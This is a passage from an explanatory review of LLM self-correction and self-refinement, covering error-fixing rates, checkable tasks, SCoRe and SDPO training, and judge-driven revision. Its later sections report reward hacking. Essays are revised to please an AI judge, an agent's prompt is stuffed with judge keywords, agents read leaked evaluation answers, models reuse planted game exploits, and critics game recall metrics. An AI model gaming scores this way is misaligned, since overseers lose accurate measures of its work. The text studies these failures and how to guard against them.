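This also explains some of the disagreement in the literature, because two researchers can get opposite results from the same model if one uses a gentle prompt and the other a suspicious one.

### Whether stronger models fix fewer of their errors

The break-even table involves no assumption about how *f* changes as models improve. Li (2026) argues in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* that *f* falls, and calls this the "accuracy-correction paradox". Li had three models attempt 500 of the harder problems in a school maths set, then tested each model on the problems it had got wrong. In one test, the model had to say whether its solution was correct, and in another it had to verify and correct the solution.

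| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Errors it recognised | Errors it fixed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% (6–35%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% (22–37%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% (20–34%) |

Li's explanation is that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Redoing a calculation fixes an arithmetic slip, but a model that has misread the problem tends to misread it again. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's.

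The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek fixed five errors out of 30, and if it had fixed eight, there would be no paradox. The intervals overlap widely. The classification also comes from models that were bad at finding their own errors, and no person checked it. Any mistakes in the answer key would affect the strongest model the most, since a model can't correct an answer that was already right.

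The figures for recognising errors also need careful interpretation, because Li tested only wrong solutions and a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5's 81.5% may reflect an ability to recognise errors or just a tendency to call solutions wrong. Without correct solutions in the test, the experiment also can't show whether self-correction would have raised or lowered overall accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku recognised about one error in ten but fixed almost three in ten, so it must have fixed many of them by solving the problem again, without having identified a fault when asked.

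Li also asked the models where they thought the error was, then gave them their answer as a hint. The hints hurt two of the three models, though the paper states that they hurt all three. GPT-3.5's share of errors fixed fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%, but DeepSeek's rose from 16.7% to 26.7%. The weaker models seem to be poor critics whose hints sent them to the wrong place. DeepSeek's rise could be luck, because it is based on so few errors.

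### A critic with the author's blind spots

The correlated-error argument is that a critic is useful to the extent that it fails on different cases from the author. A model checking its own work has the same training and habits as when it wrote, and often the same text in front of it. If it has learned a rule of grammar or physics incorrectly, it will write the mistake and then approve it.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 700 of them right, and its critic approves 95% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. The second rate is roughly how often ChatGPT approved its own wrong maths answers in *Self-Refine*. The critic then approves 665 right answers and 225 wrong ones, so 75% of approved answers are right, compared with 70% of all answers. If the critic approved only 10% of the wrong answers, 96% of approved answers would be right.

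Repeating the check may not help, because the critic may approve the same wrong answers every time. In that case, an answer would be right 75% of the time whether it had passed one review or many. If the critic's mistakes were independent from one review to the next, an answer that passed three reviews would be right 83% of the time.

Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, a preprint without peer review, puts the argument in the language of information theory:

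*I*(*T*; *S* | *G*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *Z* | *G*)

*G* is the answer, *T* is whether it is correct, and *S* is the critic's score. *Z* is a hidden variable that marks the kinds of question on which this family of models tends to fail. *I* measures how much information one quantity gives about another once the answer is known. The inequality means that the score can't give more information about correctness than the models' shared weaknesses do. Brilliant proves a similar limit for any number of repeated reviews.

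The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the assumption that, given the answer and the shared weaknesses, the critic learns nothing more about correctness by reading the question. A model violates this assumption when it substitutes its solution back into an equation or runs a test. Brilliant says this too, and adds that the limit constrains nothing unless someone defines *Z* in advance and shows that it carries little information. So the theorem describes a possible bad case, and only experiments can show how often models are in it.

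Brilliant cites two. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui gave 14 models the same errors, presented both as someone else's work and as their own. The models could correct the errors in someone else's work, but on average they failed to correct 64.5% of them in their own. This result fits only one version of the argument, though it is usually taken as support for the argument as a whole. A model that spots an error in someone else's work has the knowledge to spot it, so the fault must lie in how it treats text that it takes to be its own. If so, giving the same answer to a fresh copy of the model, without the reasoning that led to it, might help. Brilliant recommends this but calls it a rule of thumb that still needs testing.

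The other study, by Kim and colleagues (2025), is about shared ignorance. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 33%, since three of the four options were wrong. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, models of the same design, and more capable models. A second model is therefore a less independent critic than it looks, even apart from any bias a judge may have toward its own writing.

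### Where checking is easier than solving

The argument is weakest on tasks where checking an answer takes no insight. In a satisfiability (SAT) puzzle, the solver has to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a long formula holds. Finding such a setting can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical. For example, the clause "not *g*, or *f*, or *a*" fails if *g* is true and the other two are false, and the checker doesn't need to know how the solver arrived at those values.

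*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT, hard reasoning questions, expert-knowledge questions and word games. On SAT, each model saw its first answer and revised it. On the reasoning and knowledge questions, it wrote a critique before revising. Pooled over the models, self-correction helped on every benchmark, a much more favourable result than Huang and colleagues found. We can fill in Yang and colleagues' formula using the paper's counts of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The table compares SAT with the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

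| Model and task | Before | After | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 100% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 92.7% | 99% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 34.5% | 62% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH | 39.0% | 42.8% | 92% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84.0% | 85.1% | 97% | 25% |

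On SAT, there is almost no trade-off between keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept every right answer and fixed three quarters of the wrong ones. On BBEH, the same model changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones and ended slightly less accurate than it began. Its knowledge and habits were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how easy the answers are to check.

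It is less clear how much of this is due to criticism, because Stav and colleagues never had the models solve the problem again without seeing their first answer. The second pass also gives a model more room to reason. A blind retry would probably have turned some right answers on SAT into wrong ones, so the near-perfect record there suggests that the models did check their work. The gains on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, are more doubtful, because a model that starts close to chance can guess again with little risk to its score. On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5% while abandoning more than three quarters of its right answers.

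Stav and colleagues had two stronger models rate how checkable each type of problem in BBEH was. The more checkable types tended to gain more from self-correction, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Types rated low on both checkability and reasoning, such as recommending a film, did not improve or got worse. Codenames, a game in which a one-word clue has to point to several words, also has no clear standard of correctness. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and its score dropped, although the other four models improved. A developer who sees a model revise nearly everything has good reason to suspect that its revisions don't depend on the quality of the original work.

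Some ordinary tasks can be made checkable by splitting them into parts. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of listing politicians who were born in New York. A model may struggle to produce a list with no wrong names, but it can check each name separately, which is easier. They consider such tasks exceptions. A model critic is also less necessary for the tasks that are easiest to check, since a few lines of code can check a SAT solution without error.

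### Training a model to correct itself

A model could also learn to correct itself. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind began with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on competition maths fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. It kept 70% of its right answers and fixed about 10% of its wrong ones. To make up for the right answers it lost, it would have had to fix a third of the wrong ones.

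Training the model to imitate successful corrections did not work well in any of the versions tested. A model trained only on examples where it had corrected a wrong answer still couldn't tell when to change an answer, and its accuracy fell by 14 points on revision. One version also trained on examples of right answers left unchanged. It never turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so its accuracy stayed at 55.0%.

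They found two causes. First, the collected examples contained the old model's mistakes, while the trained model made different ones, so it learned to fix errors it no longer made. Second, the easiest way for a model to score well on such training is to give its best answer at the first attempt and not revise it.

The method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on mistakes the model makes during training. The first stage rewards a good second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written, so that the model can't succeed by improving only the first. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second. In one example, the model had to find the remainder when (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) is divided by 7, given that *n* leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7. The trained model multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 and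 gave the remainder as 1. When told that there might be an error, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, and got 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

Kumar and colleagues report that their original model lost 11.2 points on competition maths when it revised its answers, while the trained model gained about 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. The trained model's gain from revising is modest, but it had no answer key when it revised. They also report that, beyond a certain number of samples, using some for revision worked better than using all of them for independent attempts.

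The training did use an answer key to decide which revisions to reward. SCoRe is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to use what it knows when it revises, but it doesn't show that a model can learn this from its own judgement.

### Checking inside long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, seem to have made separate rounds of self-criticism unnecessary. Their working is full of phrases like "wait" and "let me check". In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this checking changes the outcome. They collected 3,427 chains of reasoning from each of eight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, on five sets of maths problems. Another language model marked every point where the working reached a possible answer, and human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of its marks. The researchers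 counted everything between one possible answer and the next as a reflection.

More than 90% of the reflections kept the same answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the working, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, though the reverse would make more sense.

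The 90% figure makes checking look more futile than it is. If a model finds the right answer and confirms it five times, all five confirmations are counted, even though there was nothing to correct. The gain in accuracy is a better measure. If a model's first answer is right 70% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points means that it corrected about 12% of its errors, net of any it introduced. All eight models gained accuracy, whereas the models of 2023 lost accuracy when they reviewed their work. But Kang and colleagues didn't count checking done before the first candidate answer. If a model notices a wrong sign halfway through a calculation and fixes it, the correction only improves the first answer.

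Their training experiment suggests that much of the benefit of reflection shows up in the model's first answer. They trained two small models on chains of reasoning cut off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. The models trained on the longest chains were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

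Maths is a favourable case because a model can redo a calculation, whereas it can't work out a date it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes how gpt-oss-20b went from writing "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure" while reasoning about a factual question, though 2005 was wrong. With longer reasoning, wrong answers of this kind appeared earlier in the working and were repeated more often, along with invented details that supported them.

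*Illusions of reflection* (2025) found a similar weakness in an open-ended task with strict rules. Reflection raised the pass rates of all the models tested, but 85% of the attempts after reflection repeated the same type of failure. In one of them, the reasoning model o4-mini restated the rule against copying existing test questions and then chose an existing question. Reasoning models gained less from reflection than the others (0.04 against 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1), but with only 64 sessions in all, the difference could easily be due to chance.

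The models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may check their work better. The number of corrected answers alone wouldn't show whether they do, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also has fewer to correct. It would be more informative to measure Yang and colleagues' two shares separately on problems where the model can redo the work and on questions where it can only remember the answer.

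## When revision pleases the judge and not the reader

A program can check the answer to a maths problem but not the quality of a college essay. When a model revises an essay, its only measure of progress is the judge's score, which is a proxy for what readers would think. The score can rise much faster than the quality, and it can keep rising while the essay gets worse.

### Where half the gain goes

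Suppose a model writes 16 drafts and a judge picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the draft's true quality plus an error unrelated to quality. Quality and error each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft scores on average 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5 units, more than an average draft.

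The winning draft's quality is only about 1.25 units above average. It won partly because it was good and partly because the judge overrated it, and when quality and the judge's errors have equal spreads, each accounts for half of the lead in score. If the judge's errors had twice the spread, the gain in score would rise to about 3.9 units while the gain in quality would fall to about 0.8, so a big jump in score can be a sign of a poor judge.

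Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula:

E[*X* | score = *s*] = E[*X*] + (*s* − E[*X*] − E[*Z*]) × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*))

Here *X* is quality, *Z* is the error, E is an average and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a higher score always means higher expected quality. The score exaggerates progress, but choosing by score is still better than choosing at random.

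### Why quality can also fall

When Gao and colleagues ran the experiment, quality did fall. Paying people to judge every output would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the public. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, the proxies, and then optimised a GPT-3 model's outputs against each proxy. One method was to pick the best of *n* outputs, and the other was reinforcement learning. The proxy's score went on rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-*n*, this curve fitted the large model's score:

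*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

The distance *d* measures how far the selected outputs have moved from what the model normally writes. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, were more robust. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *overoptimization* as the range beyond the peak, where raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

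Independent errors that follow a bell curve can't produce a peak, so either the proxy made very large errors more often than a bell curve allows, or its errors depended on the characteristics of the outputs. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the peak to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training examples, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Because the study used a second reward model in place of human judges, and its models are old, the shape of the curve is more useful than its numbers.

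Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, has an example small enough to work through by hand. A model can write five different drafts:

| Draft | How often the model writes it | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

This judge is within 0.1 of the truth on 96% of what the model writes, so an ordinary check would find it excellent. Letting it pick from more and more drafts gives these averages:

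| Drafts to choose from | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Selection needs about 200 attempts, on average, to find draft e. A reviser may get there in two, because it can read the judge's critique and follow it. If the judge overrates length, fancy words or uplifting conclusions, it will tend to recommend them, and the reviser can keep adding more, even if it doesn't recognize that it is exploiting a flaw. This seems to have happened with length in test-time preference optimization.

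### Twenty-three college essays

*In-context reward hacking* is reward hacking by a model whose weights stay fixed. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, by Jane Pan, He He and colleagues (2024), provides the most direct evidence. The study used 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One model was both author and judge, with different instructions for each role but the same written rubric. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, added an overall score, and wrote advice. The author then rewrote the essay. This cycle ran five times.

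For comparison, the researchers hired 23 annotators, all with a humanities degree or a job teaching humanities, to score the essays by that rubric. Three annotators graded each essay. No annotator saw two essays from the same chain of revisions, so none could give credit for apparent progress.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the annotators' and levelled off. The annotators' scores improved somewhat at first, then stalled and fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

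One essay in the paper's appendix suggests what went wrong. A student describes how most of a choral speaking team didn't turn up for practice, and ends with a joke about the team's later success. The judge asked for deeper reflection on what the experience had meant. The author kept the joke and added two sentences after it about leadership and "fostering an environment of motivation and collaboration". The judge raised the depth score from 7 to 9, though a reader might well think the joke was the better ending. In the next round the author returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered the depth score to 8 and the detail score from 9 to 7.

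Jane Pan and colleagues also had the same model, GPT-3.5, score each essay without the earlier rounds in its prompt. Those scores stayed close to the annotators'. So the model could grade these essays reasonably well, but did worse when its prompt contained the conversation that had produced them.

They then varied how much of that conversation each role could see, giving the author and the judge either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number of rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the annotators', and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one role saw more history than in the one-round setting. They conclude that whether the two roles share a context affects the gap more than the context's length does.

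Their explanation is that one model makes the same mistakes in both roles, so the essay drifts towards text that both roles misjudge. But the judge that saw each essay on its own was also the same model, and it should have made those mistakes too. Perhaps a judge that can see its own earlier advice gives credit when the author follows it, but that doesn't explain why the gap shrank when the judge saw more history than the author did. The evidence for this part is also thin. Each setting had only 23 essays, and finding a significant gap in one setting but not in another doesn't show that the two gaps differ significantly.

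GPT-4 showed a weaker version of the effect. Its scores were still too high, but the annotators' scores tended to rise in the later rounds instead of falling. These results show that in-context reward hacking can happen, but both models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how common it is in current models.

### Side effects and self-preference

Some researchers use "in-context reward hacking" for a different problem. According to Jane Pan and colleagues, Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024) had a model repeatedly revise tweets to make them more engaging, and simulated human raters found the tweets increasingly toxic. A judge could score engagement perfectly and still miss this problem, because it wasn't scoring toxicity. Adding toxicity to the rubric would address it. In the essay experiment, the judge already had the same rubric as the annotators but was wrong about the qualities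 it was scoring.

A model may also become a worse judge of its own text as it revises. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured this with a simple average:

Bias = (1/*n*) Σ (model's score for its own output *i* − true quality of output *i*)

Their main test was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, with ten rounds of self-criticism. Scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25. An automatic metric, which compares a translation with a reference version, usually stood in for true quality. By that metric GPT-4 and Gemini did not improve over the ten rounds, while their scores for their own work went up. One graduate student also graded 50 Yoruba translations from the start and 50 from the end for each of three models:

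| Model | Overrating before revision | Overrating after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

In one case, GPT-4 had to translate a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. It wrote instead about four rats without diabetes that had developed it. Its revisions changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then to "elaborated", but did not correct the animals, their number or the course of the disease. GPT-4 scored its successive versions −11, −10 and 0, while the human scores were −11, −12 and −11.

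Part of the growth in bias comes from the experiment's design. The software kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the last version, so the recorded score could never fall. Each accepted revision was also likely to be one the model had overrated, as in the example with 16 drafts. The bias would have grown somewhat even if the model's tendency to overrate its own text had stayed the same. Xu and colleagues saw the same effect without revision. When Llama 2 7B picked the translation it rated highest from 32 of its own, its bias was 20.9, compared with 8.8 for a single translation.

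Another of their tests is better evidence that a model prefers its own style. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini reworded translations from a separate system without being told to improve them. The rewording lowered the quality, but the models rated it as an improvement. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the translations before rewording them.

Self-revision did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand with each round, as measured by a second automatic metric. A reader who doesn't know Yoruba would have less reason to doubt the smoother sentence about rats.

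### Weights, selection and prompts

Wahi compares how the same flaw in a judge can affect a system through training, selection among outputs, or changes to its instructions. If a judge overrates long answers, training can make the model wordier, selection can keep its wordiest answers, and a prompt edit can add an instruction to elaborate. The paper offers definitions, proofs and the five-draft example, but no new experiments on language models.

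*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a first-hand account, describes an automatic optimiser that was revising the instructions of an agent that had to identify defects and explain its reasoning. One revision raised the share of explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the precision of the agent's defect reports didn't change. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the new instructions made the agent begin every explanation with standard wording full of them.

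Revising an essay to please the judge rather than the reader harms only that essay. A bad instruction in a shared prompt affects every output that follows, but anyone can read the instruction and delete it. Developers can't do the same with a behavior that training has put into the weights. When the judge's score is also the training reward, training can even collapse.

Even for a small change, the proven limit on how much a judge's overestimate can grow is weak. Wahi proves that the overestimate can grow by no more than *M* × *d*/√2, where *M* is the range of the judge's errors and *d* is the same distance as in Gao and colleagues' curve. For the best of 16 drafts, *d* is about 1.35, so the limit allows the overestimate to grow by up to 96% of the full range.

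Suppose the judge in the five-draft example instead gives a score of 0.90 to draft a, the worthless draft that the model writes half the time. Picking whichever of just two drafts the judge scores higher then cuts average quality from 0.31 to 0.18. The harm starts with the first step because the judge overrates a draft the model already writes. Limiting the length of a prompt edit gives even less protection, since one added line can greatly change a model's behaviour.

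### Critics that game their own metric

Developers can also train the critic, which requires a way to measure how good a critique is. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses, critique both and choose the better one. The usual reward for such a model depends only on its choice, and with two options, a model can often choose correctly for a bad reason.

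In one example, two responses explain what caused the French Revolution. The model critic rightly prefers the first, but it describes both as factually correct and praises the first for its structure. The human critic had objected that the second response contained historical errors. Anyone revising that response on the model's advice would reorganise it and leave the errors in. About 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct choices came with a flawed critique, as did 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A critique counted as flawed if another model judged that it didn't match the human one closely enough, so a few of these critiques may have made good points that the person had missed.

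Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for resembling human critiques. They first tried *recall*, the share of the human critic's points that the model also makes. The model learned to make many criticisms. If the human made two points, a critique with 20 points that includes both has perfect recall, even if the other 18 are useless to a reviser. The training reward rose while performance on separate benchmarks fell.

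They then switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of the model's points that match the human's. The critique with 20 points would get only 0.18 out of 1. This worked better, but in long training runs the model began to repeat identical criticisms, which a scorer would reward if it counted each repetition as a new match. Responses became very long, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for correct choices fell. The researchers told the scoring model to check for repetition first.

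The second reward revealed the problem because it came from known preferences and did not depend on the critique's wording. Without it, the rising similarity score would have looked like progress. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, reports a similar weakness in reward models that score each step of a solution. These reward models often help a system choose among finished solutions, but models trained against them can exploit their noisier scores.

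### Newer models

Recent studies test parts of this on models from 2026, though none has people score an essay after every round, as Jane Pan and colleagues did. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had four judges compare writing by human experts with writing by Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta. The weakest judge, Qwen3.5-27B, rated the model's stories 0.55 points above the experts' and its encyclopedia articles 0.39 points above, while the stronger judges preferred the experts' work. On sections of research papers, all four judges favoured the human writing. A loop that revised stories to satisfy the weakest judge would probably make them less like expert writing, and therefore worse if the experts' work is the right standard.

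*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a series of text-based games with planted exploits, keeping the earlier games in the prompt. The models often needed several games to find an exploit, but once a model had used one, it almost always did so again. Two other models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never cheated in this setting. Each model had only 20 runs, and breaking the rules of a game is very different from overwriting an essay. Still, the result shows that some current models carry a successful exploit forward in their context with no change to their weights.

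### Separate contexts and other judges

The easiest precaution is to show the judge only the current draft. In the essay experiment, GPT-3.5's scores stayed close to the annotators' when it graded this way. However, that judge's feedback never guided the revisions. If it had, the essays might also have drifted towards whatever the judge overrated, so the evidence better supports using such a judge to measure progress than to guide revisions. Giving the author and judge different amounts of history also seemed to help, but the reason is unclear and the finding comes from two old models.

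Jane Pan and colleagues didn't test the obvious next step, using another model as judge. When Xu and colleagues replaced self-criticism with an external critic, all three models' translations improved. In the mice example, GPT-4 translated the animals correctly after one round of this feedback and their age after two, and the human score rose from −11 to −1. But the external critic could see the reference translation, so this is another case of privileged information helping. It doesn't show that a second model without the answer would help too.

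A stronger judge seems safer than one that is merely different. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that rubrics tuned for one strong judge also worked with another. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the bias of Llama 2 70B stopped growing after about five rounds, while that of the 7B and 13B versions kept rising. *RLSR* (2025) trained models against language model judges and found that deceptive formatting and misleading calculations easily fooled small judges but not GPT-4o. The GPT-4o tests were in formal reasoning, where a judge can check more of the work than it can in prose.

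Agreement between judges can be falsely reassuring. *BAITBENCH* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge whether agents had used forbidden shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and the two models agreed on 93.6% of runs. It then compared some of their verdicts, picked mostly from hard cases, with human verdicts. In the 23 of these cases where the models agreed, their verdict matched the human's 18 times. The match would no doubt have been closer on ordinary cases, but a loop that optimizes against its judges will tend to produce hard ones.

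### Fewer rounds, human readers and verifiers

Stopping early keeps most of the benefit in several of these studies. The annotators' scores for GPT-3.5's essays improved little after the first rewrite, except on grammar. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), the average score rose from 59% to 76% over three rounds, and 13 of those 17 points came right after the first round of feedback. The same grader scored the projects and guided the revisions, so the scores alone don't show that the projects got better. Final scores also differed by an average of 21 points across three runs of the same writer and grader, which is more than the whole gain, although the difference was 7 points without the two least consistent models.

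Gao and colleagues' results also support stopping early. Penalising their model for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect as ending training sooner. Neither method improves the best result that training against a bad judge can reach, and stopping at the right point requires some way to tell when actual quality is highest. The judge's score can't be used for this because it keeps rising after quality has peaked.

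Some outputs may be better left alone. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) asked subject experts to compare original answers with refined ones. When experts chose a critique-refined answer as the best, 52% said it needed no more work, compared with 42% when they chose the original, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study recommends refining an answer only when its estimated quality is below a usable level, which would at least avoid needless changes to good drafts.

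Human readers are the most direct check, but they are expensive. The essay experiment produced about 460 rewritten essays per model, each graded by three annotators, for nearly 1,400 gradings per model. A smaller sample can mislead. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that was tuned on 15 cases until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, it matched 51.9% of the time. It also matters which outputs people check. The judge in Wahi's example would pass any test on first drafts but fail on the drafts it had selected. Readers should therefore see outputs from late in the loop mixed with early ones, without any sign of which is which.

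A verifier avoids the problem when part of the task has a definite answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that a judge shown a candidate answer without a reference answer tends to rate how plausible the candidate looks. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer first cut its approval rate for wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. This stops a persuasive answer from influencing the judge before it has answered the question itself, but the judge can still be wrong, so it isn't a true verifier.

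Verifiers also need protection. In early runs described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents read the answers from earlier evaluation results left in their workspace. Wahi recommends keeping some test cases inaccessible to the optimiser and planting a few with deliberately wrong reference answers, because an agent that gives one of those answers has probably seen it.

A program could check an essay's length, or whether a rewrite still has the right date and number of absent students, but not whether the student's joke should have been left as the last line.

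## Training a model on its response to feedback

Developers can make a gain from feedback last beyond one conversation by changing the model's weights or by storing the lesson in a prompt used in every later conversation.

The usual way to change the weights is reinforcement learning on scores. In a common version, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times, and the software compares each attempt's score with the group's average:

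*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of attempt *i*, and *A*ᵢ is its *advantage*, which sets how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely. If two of eight programs pass their tests, the average score is 0.25, so each passing program gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. Every token in a program gets the same advantage, including tokens in correct lines. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even if the error messages identified the fault.

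### Rereading an attempt with the error in view

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use those error messages. Their method, *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization* (SDPO), works as follows.

1. The model writes several attempts at a question *x*.
2. The software runs each attempt *y* and collects feedback *f*, such as an error message.
3. The same model receives the question again with *f* in its prompt. It writes nothing new. At each position in the original attempt, it computes how probable each possible next token now is.
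4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with the feedback.

They call the model with the feedback the "self-teacher" and the model without it the "student". Training minimises the difference between the two:

*L*(θ) = Σₜ KL( π(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ‖ stopgrad π(· | *x*, *f*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) )

Here π is the model's distribution over the next token, *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the attempt before position *t*, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. "Stopgrad" holds the self-teacher's probabilities fixed during each update. Without it, the model could reduce the divergence by learning to ignore the feedback.

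Suppose a model has to write a function that averages a list, and it writes only `return sum(xs) / len(xs)` as the body. A test with an empty list produces the feedback "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero". Without this feedback, the model gave `return` a 90% probability as the first token and `if` a 10% probability. With the feedback in its context, it gives them 20% and 80%. In SDPO, a token's advantage is the logarithm of its probability with the feedback divided by its probability without it, so `return` gets log(0.2/0.9), or about −1.5, and `if` gets log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. At later tokens, such as `len`, the probabilities are mostly the same with and without the feedback, so training changes little. The model becomes more likely to start by checking for an empty list, although none of its attempts did so.

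On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest programming problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy started at 27.9%. GRPO raised it to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. Science questions and tool use had no error messages, so the self-teacher was given one of the model's correct attempts instead. On those tasks, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

In the programming experiment, the model was tested on the same 131 problems it trained on. Training used half of the tests for each problem, and the final evaluation used all of them. The comparison with GRPO is still fair because both methods had this advantage, but the 48.8% result doesn't show that the model would avoid the same errors in new problems. This overlap also makes the paper's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 (40.5%) a poor one.

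The researchers also varied what the self-teacher saw:

| In the self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after 60 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and test output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct attempt by the same model, if there was one | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

With error messages alone, the student reached 39.9%, slightly below the 41.2% that GRPO reached after 80 steps with scores alone. Most of SDPO's lead therefore depends on combining the messages with correct solutions the model had already found. Adding the failed attempt made the self-teacher worse, and the share of its programs that gave the same output as the failed attempt rose from about 10% to 30%. This looks like the copying seen in earlier experiments whenever past attempts stayed in the prompt.

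SDPO suits stronger models because the self-teacher has to interpret the feedback. It barely beat GRPO with Qwen3-0.6B and did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing the SDPO and GRPO advantages helped the 0.6B model but slightly hurt the larger ones.

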